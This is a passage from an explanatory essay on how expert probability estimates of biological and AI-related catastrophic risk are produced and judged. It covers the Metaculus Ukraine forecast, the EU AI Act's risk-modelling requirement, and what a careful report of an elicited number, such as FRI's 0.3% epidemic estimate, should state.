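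Her evidence that forecasts can be useful is less convincing for rare events. She cites the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Those forecasters could watch troop movements, and they learned the outcome within weeks. Someone who tracks estimates of biological risk may see them rise and fall for decades without learning whether any of the changes were justified.

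Governments may not be able to avoid such estimates. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define those methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. A developer could therefore comply with either a careful elicitation or an estimate like Lugar's 50%, and regulators need a way to tell the difference.

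### What a good report of an elicited number includes

The critics and the defenders largely agree on how forecasts should be reported. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and praise the XPT for doing so. Booker and colleagues want organisers to test their questions on a small group first, ask for ranges as well as single answers, record the experts' reasoning, and plan the analysis before sending the questions out. The XPT's estimates of extinction by pathogen fall short of these standards because FRI, to avoid spreading dangerous ideas, did not collect the reasoning behind them.

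Before giving a probability, a report should state the exact question, including the event, threshold, place, period and any assumption about AI. Readers need the AI assumption to tell the 0.3% from the 1.5%. If the event isn't defined, they may treat the 21% from the survey of 272 AI experts as a forecast about biology, although it also covers cyberattacks and other weapons.

Readers also need to know who answered, how the organisers found them, when they answered and what they knew about AI at the time. The report should give the median, the mean and the spread of individual answers, because a confidence interval around the median does not show that spread. It should also state whether people answered in percentages or odds, which figures they saw beforehand, and which inputs come from data and which from judgement.

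A fair summary of FRI's first result might read: "Between December 2024 and February 2025, 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic, with or without AI, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median was 0.3%. Most of them expected AI to match leading virologists only after 2030, but it did so within months. The estimate is a judgement, and no data can yet show whether one several times higher or lower would be more accurate." A headline would probably give only the 0.3%, but the added context helps an official judge how much to rely on it.
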